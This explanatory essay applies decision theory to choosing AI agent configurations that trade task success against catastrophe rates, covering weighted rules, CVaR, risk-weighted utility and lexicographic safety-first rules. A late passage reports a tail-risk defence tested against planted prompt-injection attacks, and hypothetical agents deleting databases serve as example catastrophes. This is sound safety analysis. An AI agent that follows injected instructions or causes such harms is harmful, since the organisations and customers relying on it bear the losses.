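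Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella describe rank reversal as a clear contradiction of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the order of two options shouldn't depend on a third. Thomas Saaty, who invented the method, and Luis Vargas defended rank reversal in *The legitimacy of rank reversal* (1984). According to *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP*, reversals don't invalidate the method but limit the situations in which it is suitable. It is not suitable for choosing a configuration if the rates are known, because the availability of D gives no information about how much harm a deleted database does.

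### Finding the weights

The usual remedy is swing weighting. Parnell and Trainor (2009) explain that a weight should depend on both a measure's importance and how much the options vary on it, but that many analysts consider only importance. The Government Analysis Function illustrates this mistake with safety, which people may weight very heavily because it sounds important, even when the safest and least safe options hardly differ in safety.

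Swing weighting starts from an imaginary option that is as bad as the worst candidate on every measure. In the example, it would succeed on 10% of tasks and cause a catastrophe in 1 run in 1,000. The people making the decision then consider two improvements, which are easier to judge over 100,000 runs:

- raising the success rate to 90%, which adds 80,000 completed tasks
- reducing the catastrophe rate to zero, which prevents 100 catastrophes

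They choose which improvement they would rather have, give it 100 points, and score the other in proportion. If they give the extra tasks 100 points and the prevented catastrophes 50, the weights are two thirds and one third. The extra tasks are worth $800,000, so preventing 100 catastrophes is worth half that, $400,000. L is therefore $4,000, and B is the best choice. If D were removed, the swings would be smaller, and the organisation would have to ask them again or rescale the weights.

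Experiments suggest that people don't adjust their weights enough for the range of the options. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reviews studies that measure this adjustment with an index, where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. In one study the average was 0.34. In another it was 0.12 when people rated importance directly and 0.62 with swing weighting, so swing weighting reduced the error but didn't remove it.

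Monat illustrates the possible effect with three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. A buyer who gives price 70% of the weight, and stretches this $200 range over the whole scale, chooses the cheapest car, although it is worst or joint worst on everything else. Monat recommends fixed scales, with end points based on the buyer's wider experience rather than the available options. Fixed end points would also prevent the reversal between B and C.

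Another way to find L follows from the continuity axiom. The organisation compares an ordinary failure, worth $0, with a gamble that ends in a catastrophe with probability q and otherwise in a success, worth $10. If it is indifferent between the two at some q, the gamble is also worth $0, so 10(1 − q) = qL. An organisation that would accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 to complete a task therefore puts L at about $9,990. People find such small probabilities hard to judge, so it is sensible to use both methods and check whether they lead to the same configuration. If the organisation can estimate recovery costs and lost business directly, it can use dollars instead of scores.

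### Options that no weights select

Even with well-chosen weights, a weighted rule cannot select some frontier options. Suppose the organisation finds a configuration F that succeeds on 86% of tasks and has a catastrophe rate of 55 in 100,000. F is on the frontier because it completes more tasks than B and causes fewer catastrophes than A. But F scores higher than B only if L is below about $444, and higher than A only if L is above about $889. No L meets both conditions, so the weighted rule never chooses F.

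On a graph of success rate against catastrophe rate, F lies below the straight line joining A and B. A weighted sum can select only options that no such line passes above, so it never selects F. It also never selects Hermes with GPT-5.5, one of the five frontier configurations in *AgentS4D*. That configuration scores higher than Claude Code with GPT-5.5 only if avoiding an unsafe run is worth more than a third of a completed task, and higher than Hermes with Qwen3.7-Plus only if avoiding one is worth less than a twentieth.

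A threshold rule can choose F. A limit of 1 in 1,500 excludes A, and F has the highest success rate of the remaining configurations. The weighted rule can't choose F, and whether that is a fault depends on the organisation's aims. If the organisation can send half its tasks to A and half to B, it gets F's catastrophe rate and a success rate of 87%, so it doesn't need F. If it must deploy a single configuration and losses add up, at least one of A and B is still better than F at every L. F could be the best choice if losses don't add up, for example if the organisation's insurance covers 60 catastrophes a year and 100 would bankrupt it.

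### Harms without a price

A more basic objection is that some harms, such as a death, cannot be weighed against benefits, so any value of L is wrong. This amounts to rejecting the continuity axiom, which implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking. Stefánsson discusses a gamble between losing one's life and winning £10, which many people say they would refuse at any odds. But the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, even though that carries a small chance of being killed by a car.

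Another reply is that every choice implies a price for a catastrophe. An organisation that deploys B when A and C are available acts as if a catastrophe cost between $667 and $15,556, however it made the decision. One that puts safety strictly first and deploys D gives up 60,000 completed tasks for each catastrophe it prevents compared with C. A safety limit also implies a price, which depends on the available options. Keeney notes in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* that people usually weigh such advantages and disadvantages informally, whereas a utility function expresses their preferences in numbers. Stating L explicitly lets other people challenge it.

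The second reply is weaker than it looks as an account of what the organisation believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone whose choices fit a set of utilities may not have those utilities. The organisation may have no settled view of how a leak of medical records compares with any number of completed tasks, which would violate completeness. Its choice of B would then show only that it had to choose something. But it still exposed people to a particular risk in return for a particular benefit, as it would have under any rule.

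Weighing performance against harm is harder when other people bear the harm. When an agent deletes a software company's database, the company's customers may lose too, and an L that covers only the company's own losses is too low. Cost-benefit analysis can include other people's losses, and the Government Analysis Function describes how analysts ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price. This approach works best for losses that the organisation could reverse, such as an unauthorised payment that it can refund. It is much less convincing for a death or for leaked medical records, because no refund restores what the victim has lost. A high enough L can make the organisation very cautious about such harms, but it doesn't entitle the organisation to impose the risk on people who never agreed to it.

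## Should rare disasters count for more than their expected cost?

Under the weighted rule, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100,000 counts as a loss of $100. Many organisations would pay more than $100 to remove that risk, which makes them risk-averse. Whether they should be depends mostly on how losses combine over a whole deployment. An organisation has little reason to give catastrophes extra weight if runs fail independently and it can absorb the total loss. It has much more reason to do so if one flaw can cause many catastrophes, or if the losses could bankrupt it.

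### Curved utility and safety-first

The simplest way to be risk-averse is to have a curved utility function, under which each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before. Suppose an organisation's utility is the logarithm of its capital, and a catastrophe costs $450,000. If the organisation has $50 million, the loss is as bad as missing out on about 45,200 completed tasks, which are worth only slightly more than $450,000. If it has $500,000, the loss takes 90% of its capital and is as bad as missing out on about 115,000 tasks. Its effective L is then $1.15 million, so it should choose D, while the richer organisation should choose C. A curved utility function is consistent with the axioms of expected utility.

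In 1952, the economist A. D. Roy proposed a different approach for investors, known as safety-first. *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) describes it as minimising the probability of disaster, defined as ending up with less than some fixed amount. If any catastrophe counts as a disaster, safety-first selects D.

Safety-first can select a different configuration if the disaster is running out of money. Suppose the organisation needs to earn $500,000 from 100,000 runs to survive, and L is $30,000. D is certain to fail because it earns only $100,000, and so is A, because its 100 or so catastrophes cost about $3 million. B has a 30% chance of causing 12 or more catastrophes, which is enough for it to fail. C fails if it causes 7 or more, and the chance of that is about 1 in 12,000. Safety-first therefore selects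 C.

Roy's criterion treats missing the target by $1 as no better than missing it by $1 million, and it gives no credit for exceeding the target. It still satisfies the expected-utility axioms, with a utility of 1 for meeting the target and 0 for missing it. A common variant maximises expected wealth subject to a fixed limit on the probability of ruin. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, points out that this variant violates both continuity and independence. Subtracting a fixed penalty from utility for ruin avoids both violations. The utility function then drops suddenly at the point of ruin, so an organisation can put a very high weight on avoiding bankruptcy and still maximise expected utility.

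### Value at risk and CVaR

Two measures from finance describe the high end of a range of possible losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define value at risk (VaR) as the lowest amount that the loss has a chosen probability, such as 99%, of not exceeding. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the remaining cases, here the worst 1%.

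The 99% value at risk from catastrophes in a single run is zero for all four configurations, because even A avoids a catastrophe in 99.9% of runs. It would still be zero if each catastrophe cost $1 billion. An organisation that used this measure instead of expected loss would choose A.

Value at risk can also make a combination look more dangerous than its parts. Two agents that each cause a catastrophe in 0.6% of runs both have a 99% value at risk of zero. If they run one after the other on the same job, they cause at least one catastrophe about 1.2% of the time, so their joint value at risk is L. Rockafellar and Uryasev criticise value at risk for this and prefer CVaR.

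CVaR does distinguish the four configurations. In a million runs, the worst 1 in 1,000 is 1,000 runs. With A, all 1,000 include a catastrophe, so their average loss is L. With B, 100 of them do, so the average is 0.1L. The average is 0.01L for C and zero for D.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's main result is a formula that gives CVaR without first finding the value at risk. If b is the worst fraction, then:

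CVaR = the minimum over a of [a + (1/b) × E(max(loss − a, 0))]

Here a is a trial value for the point where the tail begins. For B, setting a to zero gives (1/0.001) × 0.0001 × L = 0.1L. Raising a by $1 adds $1 to the first term and removes only $0.10 from the second, so the total is lowest when a is zero, and the CVaR is 0.1L.

The original paper assumes that losses vary smoothly, but in the example they jump from zero to L. The value at risk is zero, so averaging every loss at or above it would include every run and give the wrong answer. The follow-up paper, *Conditional VaR for General Loss Distributions*, covers such cases. The minimisation formula gives the right answer in the example.

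The tail fraction needs to be at least as large as the highest catastrophe rate. Over the worst 1 in a million runs, A, B and C all have a CVaR of L, although A's catastrophe rate is 100 times C's. Anderson, Xu and Zhang (2014) analyse the general effect, in which CVaR approaches the worst possible loss as the tail shrinks.

### When CVaR only changes the weight

An organisation that cares about both the average and the tail could score each configuration by its mean value minus k times its CVaR, where k sets how much the tail matters. The mean value of a run is 10s − pL. With one size of catastrophe and a catastrophe rate no higher than b, the CVaR is pL/b, so:

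score = 10s − pL − k × pL/b = 10s − p × L × (1 + k/b)

This is the weighted rule with L multiplied by (1 + k/b). If L is $1,000 and b is 1 in 1,000, a k of 0.01 raises the effective L to $11,000, and the rule selects B. With a k of 0.1, the effective L is $101,000 and the rule selects C. With a k of 1, it is $1,001,000 and the rule selects D. Setting k to 1 therefore makes each catastrophe count 1,001 times, though it may look like an even balance between average and tail. The organisation would do better to debate L directly.

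Varying severities don't change this by themselves. As long as the probability of any harm is no higher than b, the tail contains all the harm, and CVaR is the expected harm divided by b. CVaR can rank two agents differently from expected harm only when at least one of them causes harm in more than a fraction b of runs. Suppose one agent does $50 of damage in 2% of runs, and another does $100,000 of damage in 1 run in 100,000. Both cause $1 of expected harm per run. But over the worst 1 in 1,000 runs, the first agent has a CVaR of $50 and the second $1,000.

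### Risk-weighted expected utility

A curved utility function can't explain every kind of caution. According to *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, no assignment of utilities fits the choices many people make in Allais's problem. In 1982, the economist John Quiggin proposed a theory that reweights probabilities instead. The philosopher Lara Buchak later defended a version of it, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), as rational.

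The calculation ranks the outcomes from worst (o₁) to best. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u(o₁) + Σ r(P(at least oᵢ)) × (u(oᵢ) − u(oᵢ₋₁)), for i = 2, 3, …

If r(P) = P, this is ordinary expected utility. Briggs, in *Risk*, uses r(P) = P², under which a 50% chance of an improvement counts as 25%. With that function, dollars as utilities and a value of −L for any run with a catastrophe, a run in the example is worth:

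REU = 10s² − L × (1 − (1 − p)²) ≈ 10s² − 2pL

When catastrophes count double and uncertain successes count for less, A is best only if L is below $580, down from $667. The threshold between B and C falls from $15,556 to about $12,000, and the one between C and D falls from $600,000 to $240,000.

When a catastrophe is very unlikely, any smooth function r multiplies its probability p by roughly a constant, which again has much the same effect as raising L. Giving tiny risks much more than proportional weight requires an r that rises very steeply near certainty.

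REU violates independence. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) argues that it also violates Betweenness, a compelling condition under which a chooser who is indifferent between two options should be indifferent to letting a coin decide between them. The paper also objects that neither expected utility nor REU lets a person's attitude to risk depend on the size of the stakes.

| Method | What it adds | Axioms it violates | Choice at L = $1,000 |
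|---|---|---|---|
| Curved utility (logarithm, capital of $500,000) | Extra weight for large losses | None | B |
| Safety-first (any catastrophe is the disaster) | A single disaster level | None | D |
| 99% value at risk in place of expected loss | The loss that 99% of runs stay within | Continuity, independence | A |
| Mean minus 0.1 × CVaR (worst 1 in 1,000) | The average of the worst runs | Independence | C |
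| REU with r(P) = P² | Less weight for uncertain improvements | Independence | B |

### Many independent runs

In his 1963 article *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson describes offering his colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused a single bet but was willing to take 100 of them. Stefánsson notes in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that 100 such bets have an average gain of $5,000 and only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money.

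Samuelson proved that this pair of choices is inconsistent with expected utility if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that the series could lead to. The colleague would then refuse the hundredth bet whatever had happened before. That makes the ninety-ninth bet the last one, so the colleague would refuse it too, and so on back to the first.

But caution about each run can be very costly over a whole series. With L at $1,000, an organisation that subtracts the full CVaR from the mean value of each run (k = 1) chooses D and earns $100,000 from 100,000 runs. With B, it would have earned about $830,000 on average, and about $820,000 even in the worst 1% of deployments, with about 19 catastrophes.

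Samuelson's theorem does not require the organisation to choose D. In his last footnote, he allows that someone might refuse one bet but accept a long series of them if single bets become acceptable at higher wealth. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) shows that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual".

Stefánsson also challenges the use of the argument against risk aversion in general. The argument relies on Event-Wise Dominance, the principle that someone who would decline an extra bet whatever the results of the earlier ones should prefer the package without it. A risk-averse person can reject this principle, because applying it means assessing the extra bet separately for each earlier result and ignoring how the bet affects the risk of the whole package. An organisation that deploys an agent for 100,000 runs is choosing a package, so it should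 look at the possible totals across all runs.

Philosophers disagree about how much risk aversion then remains. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that people who judge their choices as a long series will do roughly what expected utility recommends, even if they follow REU. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, answers that risk aversion can survive. For an AI agent, this depends partly on how many catastrophes the organisation expects:

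| Configuration | Expected catastrophes in 100,000 runs | Average in the worst 1% of deployments |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 128 |
| B | 10 | 19 |
| C | 1 | 4.4 |

A's bad deployments are only 28% worse than average, so risk-averse and risk-neutral organisations would judge A similarly. They may still disagree about C, whose bad deployments are more than four times as bad as average.

More runs make the total loss in dollars less certain. Samuelson points out that an insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers doubles its possible losses. The risk to each of the insurer's owners falls only if more owners share it. If the organisation runs A 400,000 times instead of 100,000, the typical deviation from the expected number of catastrophes rises from 10 to 20, even though it falls from 10% to 5% of the expected number. An organisation with fixed reserves has to be able to pay for the 20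 additional catastrophes.

### Shared failures and ruin

The calculations so far assume that runs fail independently. Stefánsson makes the same assumption about a firm that buys 100 laptops and declines the warranties, and says it is reasonable if the maker has thorough quality control. The assumption is less reasonable for an AI agent, because all copies of a configuration share its flaws.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that C has a hidden flaw that causes a catastrophe in 1 run in 1,000, and that without the flaw it never causes one. C's overall catastrophe rate is still 1 in 100,000, so the expected number in 100,000 runs is still one. But those runs now have a 99% chance of no catastrophes and a 1% chance of about 100. If runs failed independently at the same overall rate, the chance of more than ten catastrophes would be about 1 in 100 million.

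This can make a configuration with a lower catastrophe rate the worse choice. Suppose L is $20,000, and more than 60 catastrophes would bankrupt the organisation, at a further cost of $5 million. B's failures are independent, so it has practically no chance of causing bankruptcy, and it earns $640,000 on average. C earns $680,000 on average before the cost of bankruptcy, but its 1% chance of causing bankruptcy reduces that by $50,000, to $630,000. B is slightly better, although its catastrophe rate is ten times as high.

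This conclusion follows from expected utility with Arzac's penalty for ruin and needs no special attitude to risk. The organisation does need to know which failures can happen together, which a catastrophe rate alone doesn't show. If the organisation monitored C closely enough to notice the flaw and shut it down after five catastrophes, the organisation would stay in business and C would again be the better choice. Monitoring helps much less if the flaw affects many copies at once, for example when a supplier changes an interface they all use.

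### Choosing for other people

A developer and a customer can reasonably take different attitudes to the same risk. Thoma, in *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, asks whether an agent is acting for its user or for the people who designed and distributed it. An agent acting for a risk-averse user may need to be risk-averse in individual choices, but one acting for its designers should be risk-neutral in them, because this almost certainly gives better results over all the choices its copies make.

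The argument for the designers again assumes that failures are largely independent. If one flaw can affect every copy, risk-neutral choices could lead to a very bad overall result. The argument also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A car rental firm that loses its only database gets no benefit from thousands of successful runs at other firms. The developer could change this by compensating the firm in full and spreading the cost over all its customers, which is what Samuelson meant by sharing a risk among more owners.

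Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* adds society as a third party. It considers how to match an agent to its user's attitude to risk and how to limit the attitudes a user may choose, since a reckless agent exposes its developer to legal and reputational damage. An organisation with many customers could let them choose the more cautious configuration, priced to reflect the tasks it leaves undone.

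### Very large losses at tiny probabilities

Expected cost is an unreliable guide when possible losses have no clear upper limit. The economist Martin Weitzman described the extreme case in 2009, in work on climate change. His dismal theorem applies when limited data about a risk leave very bad outcomes with a substantial probability, and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss can then be infinite, so there is no limit to what society should pay to reduce the risk.

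The same thing can happen with an AI agent. Suppose each catastrophe costs at least $1,000, and the chance that it costs more than x dollars is 1,000/x. One catastrophe in 1,000 then costs more than $1 million. Losses between $1,000 and $10,000 add about $2,300 to the average cost, and each further tenfold range adds the same amount. If losses have no upper limit, the average is infinite, and D is the best choice however rarely the others cause a catastrophe.

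If no loss can exceed M dollars, the average cost is finite:

L = 1,000 × (1 + ln(M/1,000))

When M is $1 billion, L is about $14,800 and B is best, but raising M to $1 trillion increases L to about $21,700 and makes C best. The choice therefore depends on the size of the worst possible loss, the quantity the organisation knows least about. CVaR has the same problem because it averages the same extreme losses.

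One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested doing this below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old would die within a day. People routinely ignore such risks, and little evidence could distinguish a 1 in a billion chance of a far-fetched disaster from a 1 in a trillion chance. Without a cut-off, whoever imagines the largest disaster could decide every question.

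But applying Buffon's limit to single runs would mean treating C's catastrophe rate as zero, even though 100,000 runs have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. Applying the limit to a whole deployment avoids this mistake, but the answer then depends on what counts as one deployment. An organisation could get a risk treated as zero by assessing each day separately.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the difficulty is general. Suppose each trade in a series makes a prize ten times larger and its probability 1% lower. Each trade looks good, but after 2,000 of them the chance of winning has fallen from certainty to about 2 in a billion. Someone who accepts every trade and has transitive preferences must prefer that tiny chance to the original prize, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. Someone who stops along the way is "timid",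 because they turn down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity tends to require implausibly extreme risk aversion and can make events in distant parts of the universe relevant to a choice that can't affect them.

No theory is free of all these drawbacks, but an organisation can often avoid the problem by limiting what the agent can do. If the agent can pay out at most $5,000 and works on a copy of the database, M is known and modest, and the organisation doesn't have to guess the shape of the extreme tail.

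### Tail measures in AI systems

Researchers have used tail measures to choose prompts, train models and block an agent's actions. In an early example from 2023, *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) chose among 20 prompts for a chatbot based on Flan-T5-XXL, an 11.3-billion-parameter model. It used 3,500 test questions to find prompts for which, with 95% confidence, at least 92.5% of responses would have a toxicity score of no more than 0.05. It then picked the one with the highest average helpfulness.

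Of the 20 prompts, the one with the highest average score broke the toxicity limit in a separate test, while the one the method selected met it. The two were almost the same. Both told the model that it was a helpful chatbot, but one asked it to be friendly and the other asked it to be kind. The experiment shows that choosing by average score can break a limit on bad results even when the options look alike. The limit was a value at risk, though, so making the worst 7.5% of responses even more toxic would not have changed the result.

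*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds CVaR into training. Earlier work had trained models to improve their worst responses, but it needed a separate model for each tail fraction. Liu and colleagues train one model that takes the tail fraction as an input, so users can change it after training. Their main tests use a very small model, with 70 million parameters.

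On a test of harmful responses, where higher scores are safer, the adjustable model averaged 8.54 over its worst 20% of responses. Models trained separately for that fraction averaged 8.58, and the untrained model averaged −2.83. The choice of fraction made a large difference. A model trained on its worst 90% of responses, which is close to training on the average, scored only 5.57 on the same measure.

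More caution had no visible downside on that test, but it may have had one on a film-review task. Over the worst 20% of responses, the model trained on its worst 10% did better than the model trained on its worst 90% (0.66 against 0.29). Over the worst 80%, it did worse (0.79 against 0.89). However, results varied widely between training runs.

The researchers leave open how to set the tail fraction, and say no field that uses CVaR has a generally accepted procedure for choosing it. They tested fractions from 10% to 90%. Even the smallest is 100 times A's catastrophe rate, so a model could do well on this measure and still cause rare disasters.

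*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a tail measure to each step an agent takes. Before a step, the system samples several possible outputs, scores the risk of each, and averages the worst scores, with the most weight on the highest. It then compares this average with what remains of a risk budget for the whole task. If the step would exceed the remaining budget, the system rejects it and tries another, and after repeated failures it ends the task safely.

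They tested the system with four models on tasks containing planted attacks. Attacks in the user's instructions succeeded 45.2% of the time on average, compared with 76.9% without a defence. For attacks hidden in material the agent read, the rate fell from 48.6% to 29.7%. Performance on tasks without attacks rose slightly, from 61.8% to 63.6%.

When the researchers replaced the tail measure with a plain average, attacks in the user's instructions succeeded 78.9% of the time, no better than with no defence. This is the most direct evidence for tail measures in agents, but it probably overstates their advantage. A plain average is never higher than the average of the worst scores, so the same budget lets more steps through, and a tighter budget might have narrowed the gap. The recommended setting uses roughly the worst 5% of sampled outputs. That may be enough to catch an attack that works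 half the time, but a few samples per step will almost always miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

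## What follows from putting safety strictly first?

An organisation that puts safety strictly first doesn't have to decide how many completed tasks a catastrophe is worth. But it has to accept the safest configuration available, D in the example, however little work that configuration does. The usual remedy is to treat small differences in safety as ties. This works if the organisation measures every configuration against the same reference point, but comparing configurations in pairs can produce circular preferences.

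### The rule and the reasons for it

Let p be a configuration's catastrophe rate and s its success rate. The safety-first lexicographic rule ranks X above Y if:

p(X) < p(Y), or p(X) = p(Y) and s(X) > s(Y)

The name refers to dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use the second only when the first letters match. With three or more measures, the rule ranks two options by the most important measure on which they differ.

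One reason to use the rule is that it needs no exchange rate between safety and average performance. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) review ways of planning the movements of self-driving vehicles. They say that suitable weights depend heavily on the scenario, and that weights are easy to misinterpret and take a lot of work to tune. An order of priority, such as avoiding collisions before keeping to the lane, means the same thing in every scenario.

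An order of priority also makes clear which gains can't make up for which failures. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that should keep off lawns unless that means taking a kerb it can't climb. Avoiding such kerbs takes priority, so keeping off lawns can't make up for getting stuck at one.

The safety-first rule is also hard to weaken by argument. Suppose an organisation puts the cost of a catastrophe, L, at $20,000 and so chooses C under the weighted rule. A manager who prefers B only has to persuade colleagues that $15,000 is more realistic, and they may have no evidence against it. The safety-first rule has no such figure to revise. The manager could still try to change what counts as a catastrophe, for example by excluding deleted databases that have a recent backup, so the rule is hard to weaken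 only if the organisation fixes that definition before it sees the results.

### The cost of strict priority

Putting safety strictly first ranks the four configurations D, C, B, A, the reverse of their order by success rate. This reversal occurs on any Pareto frontier whose options all have different results, so once the organisation has discarded the dominated options, the rule selects the worst performer left.

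Choosing D over C means 60,000 fewer completed tasks, worth $600,000, for each catastrophe prevented, and the rule puts no upper limit on this loss. If C's catastrophe rate fell to 1 in 10 million, the rule would still select D. Each catastrophe prevented would then mean 6 million fewer completed tasks, a loss of $60 million that few organisations would accept to save a database.

The success rate matters only when two catastrophe rates are exactly equal, which hardly ever happens. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) notes that two randomly generated robot paths almost never have identical costs, so a lexicographic comparison becomes a comparison on the first cost alone. Catastrophe counts from tests of AI agents can tie because they are whole numbers, but in a long test they seldom do. Two configurations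 with the same true catastrophe rate of 1 in 1,000 would have equal counts only about 3% of the time in tests of 100,000 runs each.

In a short test, configurations often tie at zero catastrophes. A has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without one. If it did, it would tie with D and win on success rate, so the rule meant to be the most cautious would select the most dangerous configuration.

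Automated planners that put safety first can also end up doing nothing useful. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) studies planners that can put minimising the worst single hazard on a route first. Such a planner may send a robot round in circles for ever, because another lap doesn't make the worst hazard any worse. The researchers prevent this by requiring the robot to reach its goal within a fixed number of steps. An organisation that puts safety first needs a similar minimum for performance, because otherwise an agent that does nothing will rank above every agent that carries any risk.

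### Debreu's theorem and the weights that get round it

In 1954, the economist Gerard Debreu showed that no single score, weighted or otherwise, can reproduce a lexicographic order if both measures can take any value in a continuous range. This rules out every real-valued utility function for the safety-first rule, whereas violating the continuity axiom only rules out maximising expected utility.

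Suppose such a function existed. For each possible catastrophe rate, take two configurations with that rate, one succeeding on 10% of tasks and the other on 90%. The second must score higher, and the gap between their scores must contain a fraction. Gaps for different catastrophe rates can't overlap, because both configurations with the lower rate must score above both with the higher one. Each catastrophe rate would therefore have its own fraction. But all the fractions fit in a numbered list, and no such list can hold every number between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions, so the function can't exist.

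Razzaq and colleagues prove the same result for any number of costs and conclude that no choice of weights can guarantee the lexicographic optimum when costs are continuous. This problem does not arise with a short list of options. Any L above $600,000 ranks the four configurations D, C, B, A, as the safety-first rule does. But the necessary weight depends on the list. If the organisation added a configuration with a 90% success rate and a catastrophe rate of 1 in a million, it would need an L above $8 million to keep D first.

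Finite weights also work when the scores are whole numbers with a known maximum. Razzaq and colleagues give a formula that makes one unit of a more important cost outweigh the largest possible total of the less important ones. For a test of 10,000 runs, it becomes:

score = 10,001 × catastrophes + failed tasks

The configuration with the lowest score is chosen. A configuration with even one fewer catastrophe always scores lower, because no configuration can fail more than 10,000 tasks. If a completed task is worth $10, this is the same as the weighted rule with L set to $100,010. In a test of fixed length, putting safety strictly first therefore gives the same ranking as putting a high but finite price on catastrophes.

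Halder and colleagues use the same idea for measures that vary continuously. They round each violation to one of a limited number of steps and combine the results into one number, with the most important violation in the leading digits. Ordinary software that optimizes a single score can then find the best plan, although it can't distinguish violations that round to the same step.

### Small differences as ties

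The obvious way to give performance some influence is to ignore safety differences within some tolerance. Suppose the organisation compares configurations two at a time. If their catastrophe rates differ by at most 0.00095 (95 catastrophes in 100,000 runs), it chooses the one with the higher success rate. Otherwise it chooses the safer one.

In 100,000 runs, A causes 100 catastrophes on average, B causes 10 and C causes 1. A and B differ by 90, which counts as a tie, so the organisation prefers A for its higher success rate. B and C differ by 9, so it prefers B to C for the same reason. But A and C differ by 99, which is more than the tolerance, so it prefers C to A on safety, and its preferences form a cycle.

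D doesn't resolve the cycle, because it beats A but loses to B and C. If the organisation compares two configurations, keeps the winner and moves on to the next, any of the four can come out on top:

| Order of comparisons | Final choice |
|---|---|
| B against C, the winner against D, then against A | A |
| A against C, the winner against B, then against D | B |
| A against B, the winner against C, then against D | C |
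| B against C, the winner against A, then against D | D |

Upgrades happen this way. An organisation might move from C to B and later from B to A, accepting a small loss of safety each time. Its catastrophe rate would then be 100 times the original, although it would have refused to move directly from C to A.

A tolerance of 50 catastrophes in 100,000 runs produces no cycle, and B beats each of the others. With these four configurations, cycles occur only at tolerances from 9 up to 10 and from 90 up to 100, because the catastrophe rates are so far apart. Cycles are much harder to avoid when there are many candidates with closely spaced rates.

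### Luce's semiorders and Tversky's experiment

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce analysed tolerances on a single measure in 1956 and called the resulting preferences semiorders. In his example, someone prefers coffee with one lump of sugar to coffee with five, but can't taste a tiny increase, and so is indifferent between neighbouring cups in a long series leading from one lump to five. Preference stays transitive even though indifference doesn't, so there is no cycle. A cycle can appear only when a second measure breaks the ties. The psychologist Amos Tversky called a semiorder with such a tie-breaker a lexicographic semiorder.

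Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tested whether people choose this way. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00, both in equal steps. Each gamble's card showed the chance of winning as a shaded sector of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. After a preliminary session with 18 students, Tversky selected eight who seemed likely to show the pattern, and each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times.

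Most of the eight tended to choose the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent and the better odds when they were far apart. Their choices therefore formed cycles like the one among A, B and C, with the chance of winning corresponding to safety and the prize to performance. Because Tversky selected his participants, the experiment shows that some people choose this way but not how many.

Later researchers questioned even that. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to Tversky's statistical analysis. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered his data and more than 20 other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was lacking. One difficulty is that preferences that change over time can look circular when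 averaged. Suppose someone ranks three gambles, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z on one day, Y, Z, X on the next and Z, X, Y on the third. Each day's ranking is consistent, but over the three days they choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X two thirds of the time.

Language models can show the same pattern. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave Tversky's gambles and two similar sets to 20 open-weight models and examined 300 groups of three gambles per model. They found 222 cycles in Tversky's direction and 108 in the opposite direction. One model, Qwen 3 30B, produced 54 of the 222, and the models tested are older than today's best, so the numbers may not apply to other models. Still, an organisation that asks a language model to compare candidates in pairs should check the answers for cycles.

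The dispute about how people choose doesn't affect the case against pairwise tolerances. An organisation that follows such a rule exactly, with perfect measurements, will still get the cycle among A, B and C.

### Removing the cycle

Comparing every option with the safest one removes the cycle. Jia and How and Razzaq and colleagues both do this. If p_min is the lowest catastrophe rate on the list and ε is the tolerance, the organisation keeps each configuration for which:

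p ≤ p_min + ε

The organisation then chooses the best performer among the configurations it has kept. With the tolerance at 95 in 100,000, D sets the standard at zero, so the organisation keeps B, C and D and drops A. It chooses B, regardless of the order in which it compares them.

This choice still depends on which options are available. If C and D were withdrawn, B would become the safest option and the limit would rise to 105 in 100,000. A would then qualify again and be chosen for its higher success rate. Removing two configurations that the organisation wasn't going to choose would change its choice from B to A, a problem similar to the rank reversals that badly scaled weights can cause.

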